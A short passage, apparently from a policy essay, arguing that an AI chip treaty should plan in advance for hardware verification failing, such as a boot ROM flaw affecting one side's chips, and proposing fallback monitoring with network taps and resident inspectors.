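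For now, a treaty should assume that chip evidence will eventually fail and set out in advance what happens when it does. Suppose researchers find a boot ROM flaw in a chip model that only one side uses. That side would have to switch off its chips or admit many more inspectors while its rival carried on as before, so it would have a strong incentive to keep the flaw secret. An agreed procedure could reduce that incentive, for example by letting the affected side keep running its chips in buildings with network taps and resident inspectors.
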